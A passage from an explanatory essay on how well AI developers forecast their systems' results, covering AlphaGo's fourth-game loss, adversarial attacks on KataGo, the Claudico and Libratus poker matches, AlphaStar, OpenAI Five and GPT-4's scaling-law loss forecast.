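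A team that thought AlphaGo and Lee were equally strong would also say 50%, and a confident team might say it to sound modest or keep the audience in suspense. A forecast of the score would help to separate a belief that the players were equal from doubt about the anchor. Equal players finish 3–2, one way or the other, in 62% of five-game matches, but a team with doubts about the anchor would give that score only about a 5% chance. This kind of understatement by a confident team is harder to detect from outside. The dated statements and Maddison's account fit doubt about the anchor best, but they don't show what probability anyone at DeepMind privately believed.

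### Game 4

AlphaGo won the first three games and held a strong position for the first half of the fourth, on 13 March. Then Lee played move 78, which commentators called brilliant. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and that Lee won after 180 moves. Maddison said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of Lee playing move 78 at about one in 10,000.

That low probability affected where AlphaGo searched. At each step, the search favours moves with good results so far, but adds a bonus proportional to

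P/(1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Before the search has tried either move, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus 5,000 times smaller than one with a probability of 50%. The search will therefore seldom examine the unlikely move unless the likely ones turn out badly. AlphaGo had probably looked at few of the positions that could follow move 78 before Lee played it.

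A one-in-10,000 move is not surprising in itself, because many legal moves in a Go position are very unlikely. If 200 of them each have a probability of one in 10,000, the opponent will play one of them on 2% of turns, or nearly twice in a game with 90 turns each. Most such moves are bad, but this one was good, and AlphaGo chose the wrong reply even when it could search directly from the new position. Maddison cautioned that it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss.

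DeepMind was unlikely to discover this failure through self-play ratings. Lee found such a move within four games, but test games between related versions would rarely have included one, because if one version's policy network gave the move a tiny probability, the others' networks probably did too.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) later searched for such failures systematically in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned by self-play, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacking program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

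The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could not change the result, then trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured it. The second attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move.

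Even amateurs could beat the attacker. Its 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, but KataGo is far stronger than those amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results, because the formula assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C.

A weakness of this kind can have almost no effect on an ordinary rating. Suppose a program scores 80% against its usual opponents, and a hidden flaw makes it lose one in every thousand of the games it would have won. Its score falls to 79.92%, which lowers its rating by less than one point. But an opponent who knows how to trigger the flaw may win nearly every game. The rating measures average strength against the opponents the program played, so it can be accurate and still not reveal a rare, severe failure.

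Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, and *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. That attack won 65% of games when the copy used enough search to be, by their estimate, at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

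KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. The repaired program defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers that beat it. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research from FAR AI, where several of the researchers worked.

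| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repairs | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repairs | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

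The repairs and extra search both made KataGo harder to beat, but neither stopped the attacks from working. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 search steps per move are enough for superhuman play, and every version in the table was well above that threshold. To test whether the usual type of neural network was to blame, they also built a program with a different type, but ring attacks beat it too. They concluded that self-play was a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never learn to handle positions that those opponents don't create.

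Tseng and colleagues' most thorough defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, so a developer forecasting from those games would have expected it to resist similar attacks. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 search steps per move. They then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It learned another form of the ring attack with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, and won 81% of games at 512 search steps per move.

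## Poker: estimating a small advantage under heavy luck

A much stronger player wins nearly every game of chess or Go, but luck determines the result of most single poker hands. Even an excellent poker player's advantage is small compared with the amounts won and lost, so a developer who knew exactly how much better its program was than its opponents might still be unable to predict who would be ahead after a day's play.

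Researchers used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, as their test. Each player gets two private cards, and the two share up to five public cards and bet in up to four rounds. "No-limit" means that players can bet all their chips. In the two matches described below, each side started every hand with $20,000 in chips, which served only to keep score. The players made forced opening bets of $50 and $100, called the small and big blinds. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so an average win of $10 a hand at these stakes is a win rate of 100.

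### How much luck remains

In January 2017 the program Libratus played four professionals in Pittsburgh. It led by $1,766,250 after 120,000 hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is $14.72 a hand, or 147 thousandths of a big blind.

Libratus's makers, Brown and Sandholm (2017), reported the same figure in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, with a p-value of 0.0002. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two sides were equally good. This one puts the result about 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 40. The standard error is the spread of results from hand to hand divided by the square root of the number of hands, which gives a spread of

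40 × √120,000 ≈ 14,000 thousandths, or 14 big blinds.

The spread is about $1,400 a hand, almost a hundred times the average win. The table shows how slowly luck averages out. Its last two columns give the chance that a program with a real advantage will still be behind.

| Hands played | Standard error | 95% margin | Behind, with a true advantage of 147 | Behind, with a true advantage of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
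| 1,000 | 443 | ±868 | 37% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 140 | ±274 | 15% | 36% |
| 80,000 | 49 | ±97 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 120,000 | 40 | ±79 | 0.01% | 11% |

After 10,000 hands, or nearly two days of play in the 2017 match, the margin of error was still almost twice Libratus's advantage. A program with an advantage of 50 would lose about one in nine matches of 120,000 hands. These figures treat the hands as independent, which is only roughly true because both sides changed their play during the match.

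The organizers cancelled some of the luck by having the professionals play duplicate hands. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives an example. In one room, a human holds two aces against the program's two kings and wins $5,000. In another room, the human's partner holds the kings against the program's aces, and the program wins $10,000. The program is $5,000 ahead overall because it won more with the aces than the human did. Each side held the aces once, so the advantage of being dealt them cancels out of the total.

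Duplicate hands fully cancel the luck of the cards only if both hands play out the same way. If one human folds early while the partner plays on for a large pot, the later cards affect the result in only one room. Programs also randomize some choices so that opponents can't tell when they are bluffing, and duplicate hands don't remove that luck.

A newer family of techniques, AIVAT, adjusts the results after play. Researchers know the program's full strategy, so they can work out what it would have done with other cards and average over those possibilities. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), AIVAT cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten in the original experiments. This helps a developer measure a program's strength, but it doesn't make a match's final chip count easier to forecast.

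### Claudico and the limits of testing against programs

Libratus's predecessor, Claudico, played the first match of this kind in April and May 2015, against four leading specialists. Tuomas Sandholm, Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried had built it at Carnegie Mellon. An earlier version had won the 2014 computer poker championship, beating every opponent by a statistically significant margin, which was good evidence that Claudico was strong compared with other programs. Luck matters less in matches between programs, because they can play far more hands than people can. But Ganzfried pointed out that other programs mostly play fixed strategies, whereas top professionals adapt and look for weaknesses.

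Claudico had a weakness that the professionals could find. The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to analyze, so the team solved a smaller game that allowed only certain bet sizes. When an opponent bet a different amount, Claudico treated it as a nearby allowed size. In one hand, this led the program to act as if it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in almost 10,000, and it folded cards that were worth playing. Ganzfried warned that such errors could add up against opponents who deliberately provoked them. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, seemed to consider this Claudico's biggest weakness.

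Like KataGo, a poker program can have much larger weaknesses than its results against ordinary opponents suggest. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) tested Hyperborean, a strong program from 2014, against an algorithm designed to exploit its opponent. Hyperborean lost between 721 and 4,675 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets the algorithm could make, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand.

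Some changes improve a program's test results but make it more vulnerable to people. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely chosen actions from Libratus's basic strategy, its result against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, went from a loss of 8 ± 15 to a win of 18 ± 21. The margins overlap, but Brown and Sandholm wrote that this kind of change generally helps against programs that don't adjust. It also makes play more predictable, so they didn't use it in the last two betting rounds against humans.

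Sandholm was suitably uncertain about Claudico's chances. Before the match, he said "I think it's a 50-50 proposition" and added that there was "a good chance we'll lose this thing", according to Gephardt Daily's *Computer Faces Poker Pros in No-limit Texas Hold’em*. In ShareCG's *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence*, Polk imagined that the humans had "an edge" but found the outcome very difficult to predict without knowing what he would face.

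The professionals won by $732,713 over 80,000 hands, or 0.092 big blinds per hand. Sandholm's forecast was an explicit probability, which is rare in this record, but it favoured neither side.

Claudico's makers disagreed about what the result meant. Carnegie Mellon University called it a "statistical tie" because the humans' lead wasn't quite statistically significant. In Card Player, Sandholm called such a tie "a tremendous achievement". Ganzfried called the result a "relatively decisive win for the humans", significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

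Ganzfried's description is better. The spread calculated from the Libratus match puts Claudico's result at a loss of 92 ± 97, a plausible range from a loss of 189 to a win of 5. If the sides had been equal, Claudico would have lost by this much or more only about 3% of the time. The result fell just short of a conventional standard of proof that the humans were better, which is very different from evidence that the two sides were equal.

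Individual players' results are much less reliable. Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reported that Bjorn Li won $529,033 and Polk won $213,671, so the other two had a combined loss of about $10,000. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of about $200,000 over the 20,000 hands each player played.

### Libratus: what its makers said in time

For the rematch, Sandholm and the professionals agreed to play 50% more hands. That reduced the standard error by only 18%, but it was enough to make a margin as large as the one in 2015 statistically significant.

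Playing more hands makes a result easier to interpret, but it helps much less with forecasting the winner. Suppose a developer estimates its program's advantage at 50, with a standard deviation of 100 because it is uncertain about the opponents. It should forecast a 61% chance of winning over 10,000 hands and 68% over 120,000. Even in an endless match, where luck would average out, the chance would be only 69%. To be much more confident, the developer has to learn more about how its program performs against people.

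Libratus's developers had some reasons for optimism. Spice's *Upping the Ante*, the university's announcement of the match, reported that they had used about 15 million core-hours of computing (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), compared with two to three million for Claudico. To handle unfamiliar bets, Libratus also worked out a new response to each bet in the later rounds instead of rounding it to one on the menu. Brown and Sandholm tested this method in a small poker game for which they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. It cut that figure from 1,465 to 119. Such a test avoids the problem of friendly opponents, but the researchers could not do the same calculation for the full game.

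None of this led to a published probability before the match. The announcement described the makers as calculating "what they hope will be the winning strategy", which is a goal rather than a forecast. On the opening day, Sandholm told Aupperlee (*Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*, 2017) that he had played Libratus the night before and "got destroyed". His loss is weak evidence of how Libratus would do against the world's best players, and his remark isn't a forecast either.

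The only numerical forecasts came from outsiders. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reported that Sandholm had noted betting sites were offering odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus. Those odds imply a 17–20% chance of winning, ignoring the bookmakers' profit. Polk, who was not playing this time, was confident that the humans would win again. He told Aupperlee that the program would have needed to improve substantially since Claudico, and that a large enough improvement to win was "just not that likely". The Go professionals had made a similar mistake when they judged AlphaGo by the version that beat Fan Hui. Jason Les, who had played Claudico and was about to play Libratus, was more careful and said he didn't know what to expect.

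Sandholm's most confident statement came during the match. On 21 January, Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, reported that he was "feeling good about Libratus' chances". By then the program led by $459,154 after 49,240 hands. Even if the two sides had been equally strong from that point on, Libratus would have finished ahead about 89% of the time. The score alone was reason for confidence, so the remark is only weak evidence of how well its makers understood their program.

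Libratus won the remaining hands at a rate of 185, about double its earlier rate of 93. Luck alone would produce a difference at least this large between the two parts of the match about a quarter of the time, so the scores don't establish that Libratus became stronger. Overnight repairs are still an obvious explanation for the increase. Each night, a supercomputer worked on the three most important gaps that the professionals had exposed in Libratus's strategy. Jimmy Chou, one of the four professionals, told Spice and Allen that whenever the players found a weakness, it was gone the next day.

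### What Sandholm remembered

Two days after the match ended, *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer* (Eadicicco, 2017) quoted Sandholm as saying, "I thought we had a 50-50 chance." He also said he hadn't expected to win by so much.

The dates of Sandholm's remarks make "feeling good" and "50-50" easy to reconcile, because he could have given Libratus an even chance before play began and become more confident once it was well ahead. Without the dates, he would seem to have been confident before the match and modest after it. But when he recalled the 50-50 estimate, he didn't say when he had held it. He might have meant while the team was building Libratus, on the eve of the match or after hearing the betting odds, and his view could have changed in between. He had also given Claudico the same odds two years earlier, so he may have held the same view of both programs,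 used "50-50" to mean that he didn't know, or mixed up the two occasions.

Before Claudico's match, Sandholm gave a forecast of 50%. Afterward, he said that "we had no idea before this competition" how the program would fare, and Ganzfried wrote much the same. Sandholm's remark is compatible with his forecast, but a reader who had only the remark would not know that he had given a probability.

Recollections of what the opponents thought can also change over time. Halfway through the 2015 match, Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the professionals had been "confident that they would crush Claudico". Polk's statement before the match was far more cautious. He or the others may have been more boastful elsewhere, but the university had an interest in making its program's performance look surprising.

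Libratus's two makers also remembered their expectations differently. Brown recalled that even they hadn't expected the result, but Sandholm recalled an even chance of winning, and a team that gives itself 50% shouldn't be astonished to win. The two accounts agree if Brown meant the size of the victory. However, neither is on record predicting a margin before the match, so there is no developer forecast to compare with Libratus's measured advantage, which the match established to within about 80 thousandths of a big blind.

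## StarCraft and Dota: private test matches and a program's own win estimate

DeepMind held its first matches against StarCraft professionals in secret in December 2018 and announced the results about five weeks later. The poker professionals had played in public, so anyone could compare the score with what the program's makers had said.

In StarCraft II, two players collect resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act continuously rather than in turns and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each controls one of three "races" with different units. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human games. Many versions of it then trained against one another in a league, described in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). The versions had different objectives, such as beating one particular rival, so they met a wider range of strategies than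 a program that plays only copies of itself.

### What DeepMind expected in 2018

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives a timeline of AlphaStar's development. In March 2018 Oriol Vinyals, the lead researcher, said he didn't know whether the program could beat the best human players. On 3 November, at a convention held by StarCraft's publisher, Blizzard, someone asked whether people could play against AlphaStar that day, and Vinyals replied, "For us, it's still a bit early in the research". The program was then winning about half its games against StarCraft's built-in computer opponent on the "Insane" setting, according to PC Gamer's *Blizzard will show off Google's Deepmind AI in StarCraft 2*.

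On 12 December AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO, 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. MaNa was the harder opponent because all the games were played with the Protoss race. He was one of the ten strongest Protoss players, while TLO normally played another race.

The November reply answered a question about that day, so it wasn't a failed forecast. The league that produced the winning versions ran for only 14 days and had probably not started yet. But an outsider could easily have taken the reply to mean that the program wouldn't beat professionals for another year, and would have been wrong within six weeks.

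In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals*, Vinyals recalled emailing the team before the TLO match to ask what the result would be. "I really thought we would lose like five zero", he said. The team had tested AlphaStar against a player with a matchmaking rating (a measure of skill similar to Elo) of about 5,000, and TLO was much stronger than that player. After AlphaStar won, a colleague suggested inviting someone about 1,000 points stronger than TLO, and Vinyals thought this player would be "impossible to beat".

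The email would be an excellent developer forecast if DeepMind published it, because it had a date and predicted a score. The recollection is weaker evidence, for the same reasons that Noam Brown's remark after the poker win is.

If Vinyals remembered correctly, his mistake came from the same gap in the evidence that DeepMind had faced in Go. A win over a 5,000-rated player shows that a program is probably better than 5,000, but not whether it is 5,500 or 7,000. That was a reason to be uncertain about the TLO match, but a forecast of 0–5 is confident. The mistake was harder to excuse by the time of the MaNa match, because AlphaStar's 5–0 win over TLO also set no upper limit on its strength, and it had trained for another week.

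### Forecasting a result that the developer already knows

DeepMind tried to keep the wins quiet. Alex Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who followed the project, repeats MaNa's account that project managers made the two visiting players cover their team clothing with DeepMind hoodies. In January, Blizzard's invitation to a broadcast on the 24th, titled *DeepMind*, mentioned only "more information on their research". According to Irpan, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the demonstration would be worth watching. DeepMind revealed all ten wins during the broadcast.

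Hassabis was describing games that had ended a month earlier, so his remark was not a forecast. If DeepMind had announced on 23 January that AlphaStar had a 99% chance of having beaten MaNa, it would have earned an almost perfect Brier score, but the score would not have measured foresight because DeepMind already knew the result. The broadcast could still test forecasts by Irpan and other viewers, who didn't know the results.

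Secrecy also hides failures. Suppose a developer privately gives its program a 50% chance of winning each secret match, keeps arranging matches until it wins one, and then announces only the win. It has a 75% chance of winning at least once in two matches and a 94% chance in four. The public sees only the win and cannot tell whether the developer expected it. There is no sign that DeepMind hid any losses to professionals, but its announcement would have looked the same if it had. Leaving a sealed forecast with a third party before 12 December would have solved this problem while keeping the matches secret.

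### The live game

The broadcast included one game whose result nobody knew beforehand. In the ten secret games, AlphaStar had received data about every visible unit on the map at once. A human player sees one screenful at a time and has to move a virtual camera to look elsewhere. Many people would consider this difference unfair, so DeepMind trained a new version that also had to move a camera.

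On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, the camera version of AlphaStar passed 7,000 points and was "almost as strong" as the version that saw the whole map. Vinyals put the world's best players at about 7,000, so a forecast based on this rating would have given AlphaStar at least an even chance against MaNa, but MaNa won. He repeatedly flew a transport ship in and out of AlphaStar's sight, and the program marched its whole army back and forth in response.

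One lost game is weak evidence against a rating, because even a program with a 75% chance of winning loses one game in four. How it lost is more informative. Korzekwa considers three explanations: the program couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained too little (seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December), or AlphaStar had had obvious flaws all along and MaNa had now found one. Korzekwa favours the first two. But MaNa had faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so his five losses in December are little guide to how AlphaStar would do against someone who had time to study it.

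The leaderboard could have missed this kind of flaw for the same reason Go ratings missed the ring attack. It rated the camera version against other agents from the same league, and if none of them flew transports in and out of view this way, the flaw would not have lowered its rating.

DeepMind also argued that AlphaStar had won in December through better decisions, not speed or its view of the map. It cited the camera version's rating and AlphaStar's average of about 280 actions a minute, which was lower than either professional's. But the average was the wrong measure because it didn't capture short bursts of speed. Korzekwa examined these bursts in the five MaNa games and in 15 games between professionals. In every game it won, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions a minute or more for five seconds of combat. One human won without exceeding 215, and Korzekwa found no human who clearly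 exceeded 450 in combat. Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than both players'.

In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the researcher Vanessa Volz said that some of AlphaStar's strategies were also unfamiliar to the professionals, so its wins may owe more to surprise than to better decisions. A 10–0 record that rests partly on speed, a wider view and surprise is a poor basis for predicting a match without those advantages.

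### The ladder, and an outsider who scored himself

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder, the public ranking system, against people who had agreed to take part. This version played all three races, had to move a camera and had stricter speed limits. By October it had reached Grandmaster level, which Vinyals describes as the top 200 players in a region. Kahn (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*, wrote that it could compete with the world's top players. It beat some professionals and lost to others.

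In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan revisited forecasts he had published earlier that year. In February he had predicted that if DeepMind removed only the whole-map view, AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional within a year in a best-of-five match, with any races and on any maps. That forecast was never tested because DeepMind also tightened the speed limits. Irpan had put AlphaStar's chance of doing this under tighter limits at over 50%. In the autumn he guessed that he had meant about 55%, and lowered it to 45%.

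If AlphaStar failed to reach that standard by February 2020, the earlier number would score 0.30 and the later one 0.20. But the forecast was about what AlphaStar would be able to do, and only DeepMind could arrange the matches needed to test this. Irpan no longer knew whether the company was still working on the program.

When DeepMind announced the ladder games in July, Irpan expected AlphaStar "to beat everyone in blind games by this point", a forecast he later called "rather decidedly wrong". He had reasoned that DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident of the result, so AlphaStar must already be unbeatable. He later suspected that the company had disclosed the test partly for legal reasons, and that it had been confident only that the test was worth running.

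Before the Lee Sedol match, a participant on Good Judgment Open made much the same argument, that DeepMind wouldn't have rushed into a match it expected to lose. This reasoning gave the right prediction for Go but not for StarCraft. After the secret matches, outsiders had good reason to assume that a DeepMind announcement meant a success, but this time the company was announcing an experiment.

### How OpenAI Five estimated its chances

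OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, produced its own forecasts. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, compete to destroy a building in each other's base. The teams usually take turns choosing, or drafting, their heroes before play begins. The full game had 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five could handle only 18 in 2018 and 17 in 2019. Some combinations of heroes work much better than others.

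In late June 2018 OpenAI added an output to the neural network that estimated the program's chance of winning. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the program learned from 30-second segments of games, mostly against itself, and few segments included the end of a game. For those that did, the training target for the estimate was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For the rest, the target was the network's own estimate at the end of the segment.

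Suppose the network's estimate of one side's chance of winning rises from 60% to 90% over 30 seconds, after that side kills three enemy heroes. Training then moves the estimate for positions like the earlier one towards 90%. Over a very large number of games, information about who won spreads back from the last segment of a game to the first. Berner and colleagues write that this gave the estimates "a degree of calibration and accuracy".

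OpenAI's engineers then realized that they could use the estimate to draft heroes. Before anything has happened in a game, the estimate depends on which heroes are on each side. With 18 heroes, there are 8,568 possible teams for one side and 1,287 for the other, or about 11 million match-ups. The engineers had the network estimate the chance of winning each one and wrote a search that used the results to choose heroes.

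OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. Its opening win estimate therefore approximates how often one line-up beats another when similar programs control both. The estimate contains no information about the human opponents, so it would be the same against world champions as against beginners.

### The August 2018 benchmark

On 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match in San Francisco against five players ranked in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI had presented the match beforehand as a test of whether the program could hope to compete with the best professionals later that month. Shortly before play began, Filip Wolski, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told PC Gamer, "We're feeling strong, but to be honest, it could go either way" (*How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota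 2 pros*). Merlini, one of the human players, described his team's chances as "Not zero", and his teammate Fogged suggested 20%, though neither was entirely serious.

OpenAI (2018) published the program's estimates along with the results:

| Game | Who chose OpenAI Five's heroes | Estimated chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program | 95% | Won in about 22 minutes |
| 2 | The program | 76.2% | Won in about 25 minutes |
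| 3 | The audience | 2.9% | Lost in about 36 minutes |

The average Brier score is an excellent 0.02, but the third game made it much easier to achieve because the audience had deliberately picked a bad line-up for the program, as OpenAI expected. Someone who knew only that could have forecast a 10% chance of the program winning and scored 0.01 for that game.

The first game was a better test, because human observers thought the line-ups were about even. But the wins in games 1 and 2 don't show whether OpenAI Five won because it had better heroes or because it played better than its opponents. Game 3 shows that the line-up mattered a great deal, since the same humans won once OpenAI Five had bad heroes.

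Wolski's remark is consistent with the 95% estimate. He was talking about the whole match, before anyone had drafted a hero. Taken at face value, the first two estimates implied that OpenAI Five had a 72% chance of winning the match in two straight games, but they left out the strength of the human team. Wolski couldn't know how strong that team was, and he allowed for this in his vaguer forecast.

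### Stronger opponents and new rules

OpenAI wrote the next day that the results gave it "confidence in moving to the next phase", a match against professionals at The International, the Dota world championship. It didn't predict a win, but Fogged, who had just lost, told PC Gamer, "The bots will win."

On 9 August OpenAI's program played Team Secret, a professional team, in private. The program won the first game in 17 minutes and lost the next two, according to the list of matches in Berner and colleagues. OpenAI therefore went to The International with fresh evidence, unavailable to the public, that a professional team could beat its program.

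At The International, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a team of Chinese stars. Both games lasted at least 45 minutes. OpenAI listed what had changed since the benchmark 17 days earlier. The opponents were much better. A third party had chosen the line-ups, so the program couldn't use the drafting method that had given it win estimates of 95% and 76%. The rules now gave each team one shared courier, a unit that carries items from the base, and the enemy could kill it. In the benchmark each hero had its own indestructible courier, and a constant supply of healing items let the program attack without pause.

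The program had trained with a single courier for only six days. OpenAI wrote after the losses that it had expected the change to make the program temporarily weaker, but that it didn't believe the courier had caused the defeats. The two games don't show whether OpenAI was right, because the rules, line-ups and opponents all changed at once. But the private match supports its view. The program lost two of three games to Team Secret even with the old couriers and drafted line-ups, so a strong enough opponent could beat it without any change in the rules.

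Anyone using the benchmark to forecast The International would have had to adjust for all these differences, and the program's win estimate couldn't help with the most important one. OpenAI Five had learned to estimate its chances from games between similar opponents, so the estimate couldn't account for a team that played better than it did.

### The match against OG

OpenAI trained the program for another eight months and arranged more private matches before challenging OG, the reigning world champions. The table gives Berner and colleagues' record of games from August 2018 onward.

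| Date | Opponent | Setting | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Public | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Private | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese stars | Public | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Private | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Private | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Private | 3–0 |
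| 13 April 2019 | OG | Public | 2–0 |

On the morning of the OG match, OpenAI knew that its program had won its last ten listed games against professional teams. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record, which gives a 92% chance of winning the next game and 98% for a best-of-three match. The estimate should be somewhat below 98%, because OG might have been stronger than the earlier opponents (though Irpan noted that one ranking had them only eleventh at the time) and both sides had the same heroes in two of the ten games. But neither reason made the match a toss-up. Greg Brockman told the audience that OpenAI didn't know what would happen, but he left out a good deal of evidence that its program would probably win.

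OpenAI (2019) also reported an internal comparison in which the version that played OG won 99.9% of games against the version from The International, a gap of about 1,200 Elo points. This number has the usual problem of ratings from self-play. Also, because Dota's publisher keeps changing the game, OpenAI had to run both versions on the latest release, which only the newer one had trained on. OpenAI acknowledged that this inflated the result. The ten private wins were a much better basis for a forecast because they came against people. DeepMind had lacked such evidence before it played Lee Sedol.

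OpenAI Five's own estimate of its chance of winning was much lower. Berner and colleagues report that it rose from 52.8% to 65.1% during the draft for the first OG game. This is compatible with the private record, which suggested roughly 90%, because that record reflected OpenAI Five's results against professional teams, while the estimate compared only the line-ups. OpenAI Five won the first game in 38 minutes and the next in 21.

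Conditions had changed for this match too, because OpenAI moved the program to a new release of the game eight days before it. The program still won, so a late change doesn't always ruin a forecast. The effect depends on how different the new conditions are from those the program trained on, and on how much stronger it already was than its opponents.

### Opening the program to everyone

After the match, OG player N0tail said that his team would surely win at least one of five more games, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. OpenAI had known that its earlier one-against-one Dota program would be vulnerable to clever strategies, but wrote of OpenAI Five, "we don't know to what extent the same is true". To find out, it let anyone play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. Irpan forecast that somebody would find a trick that the program handled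 badly, because so many people would be trying.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them (99.4%), losing the other 42 to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, sometimes straight after the draft. Without those games, the program won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%, so the high percentage doesn't depend on them. Humans needed 459 games to get their first win, according to GamesBeat.

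Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that a single team was responsible for ten of the 42 defeats. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team won those ten games in a row by split-pushing, or attacking in several places at once. If every team had a 1% chance in each game, a streak of ten would be practically impossible. Even a team as good as OpenAI Five would win ten straight games only about once in 1,000 attempts. This team had most likely found a strategy the program couldn't counter. A forecast based on the 99.4% average would have had the program winning almost every game against them, but it lost ten in a row.

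## Language models: predicting a large model from smaller ones

OpenAI and DeepMind could test a finished game program in private before a public match. Developers of large language models want a forecast earlier, before they commit months of computing to a training run they may not be able to repeat. They usually train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size of the model they plan to build. This method resembles the chess forecasts of 1990.

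A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computing power, or compute. Researchers call the curve fitted to this relationship a scaling law.

### GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which accompanied a model that is now several generations old. The company fitted the formula

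L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is a floor. It represents the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Take an invented family of models with a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1, and count the compute of the full-size model as 1:

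| Compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1/100 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the floor by 37%. A developer who fitted a power law without the floor to the first two rows would forecast a loss of 1.05 for the full-size model instead of 1.20. Both curves fit the small models perfectly, so the choice of formula can affect the forecast as much as the data does.

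OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and reported that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

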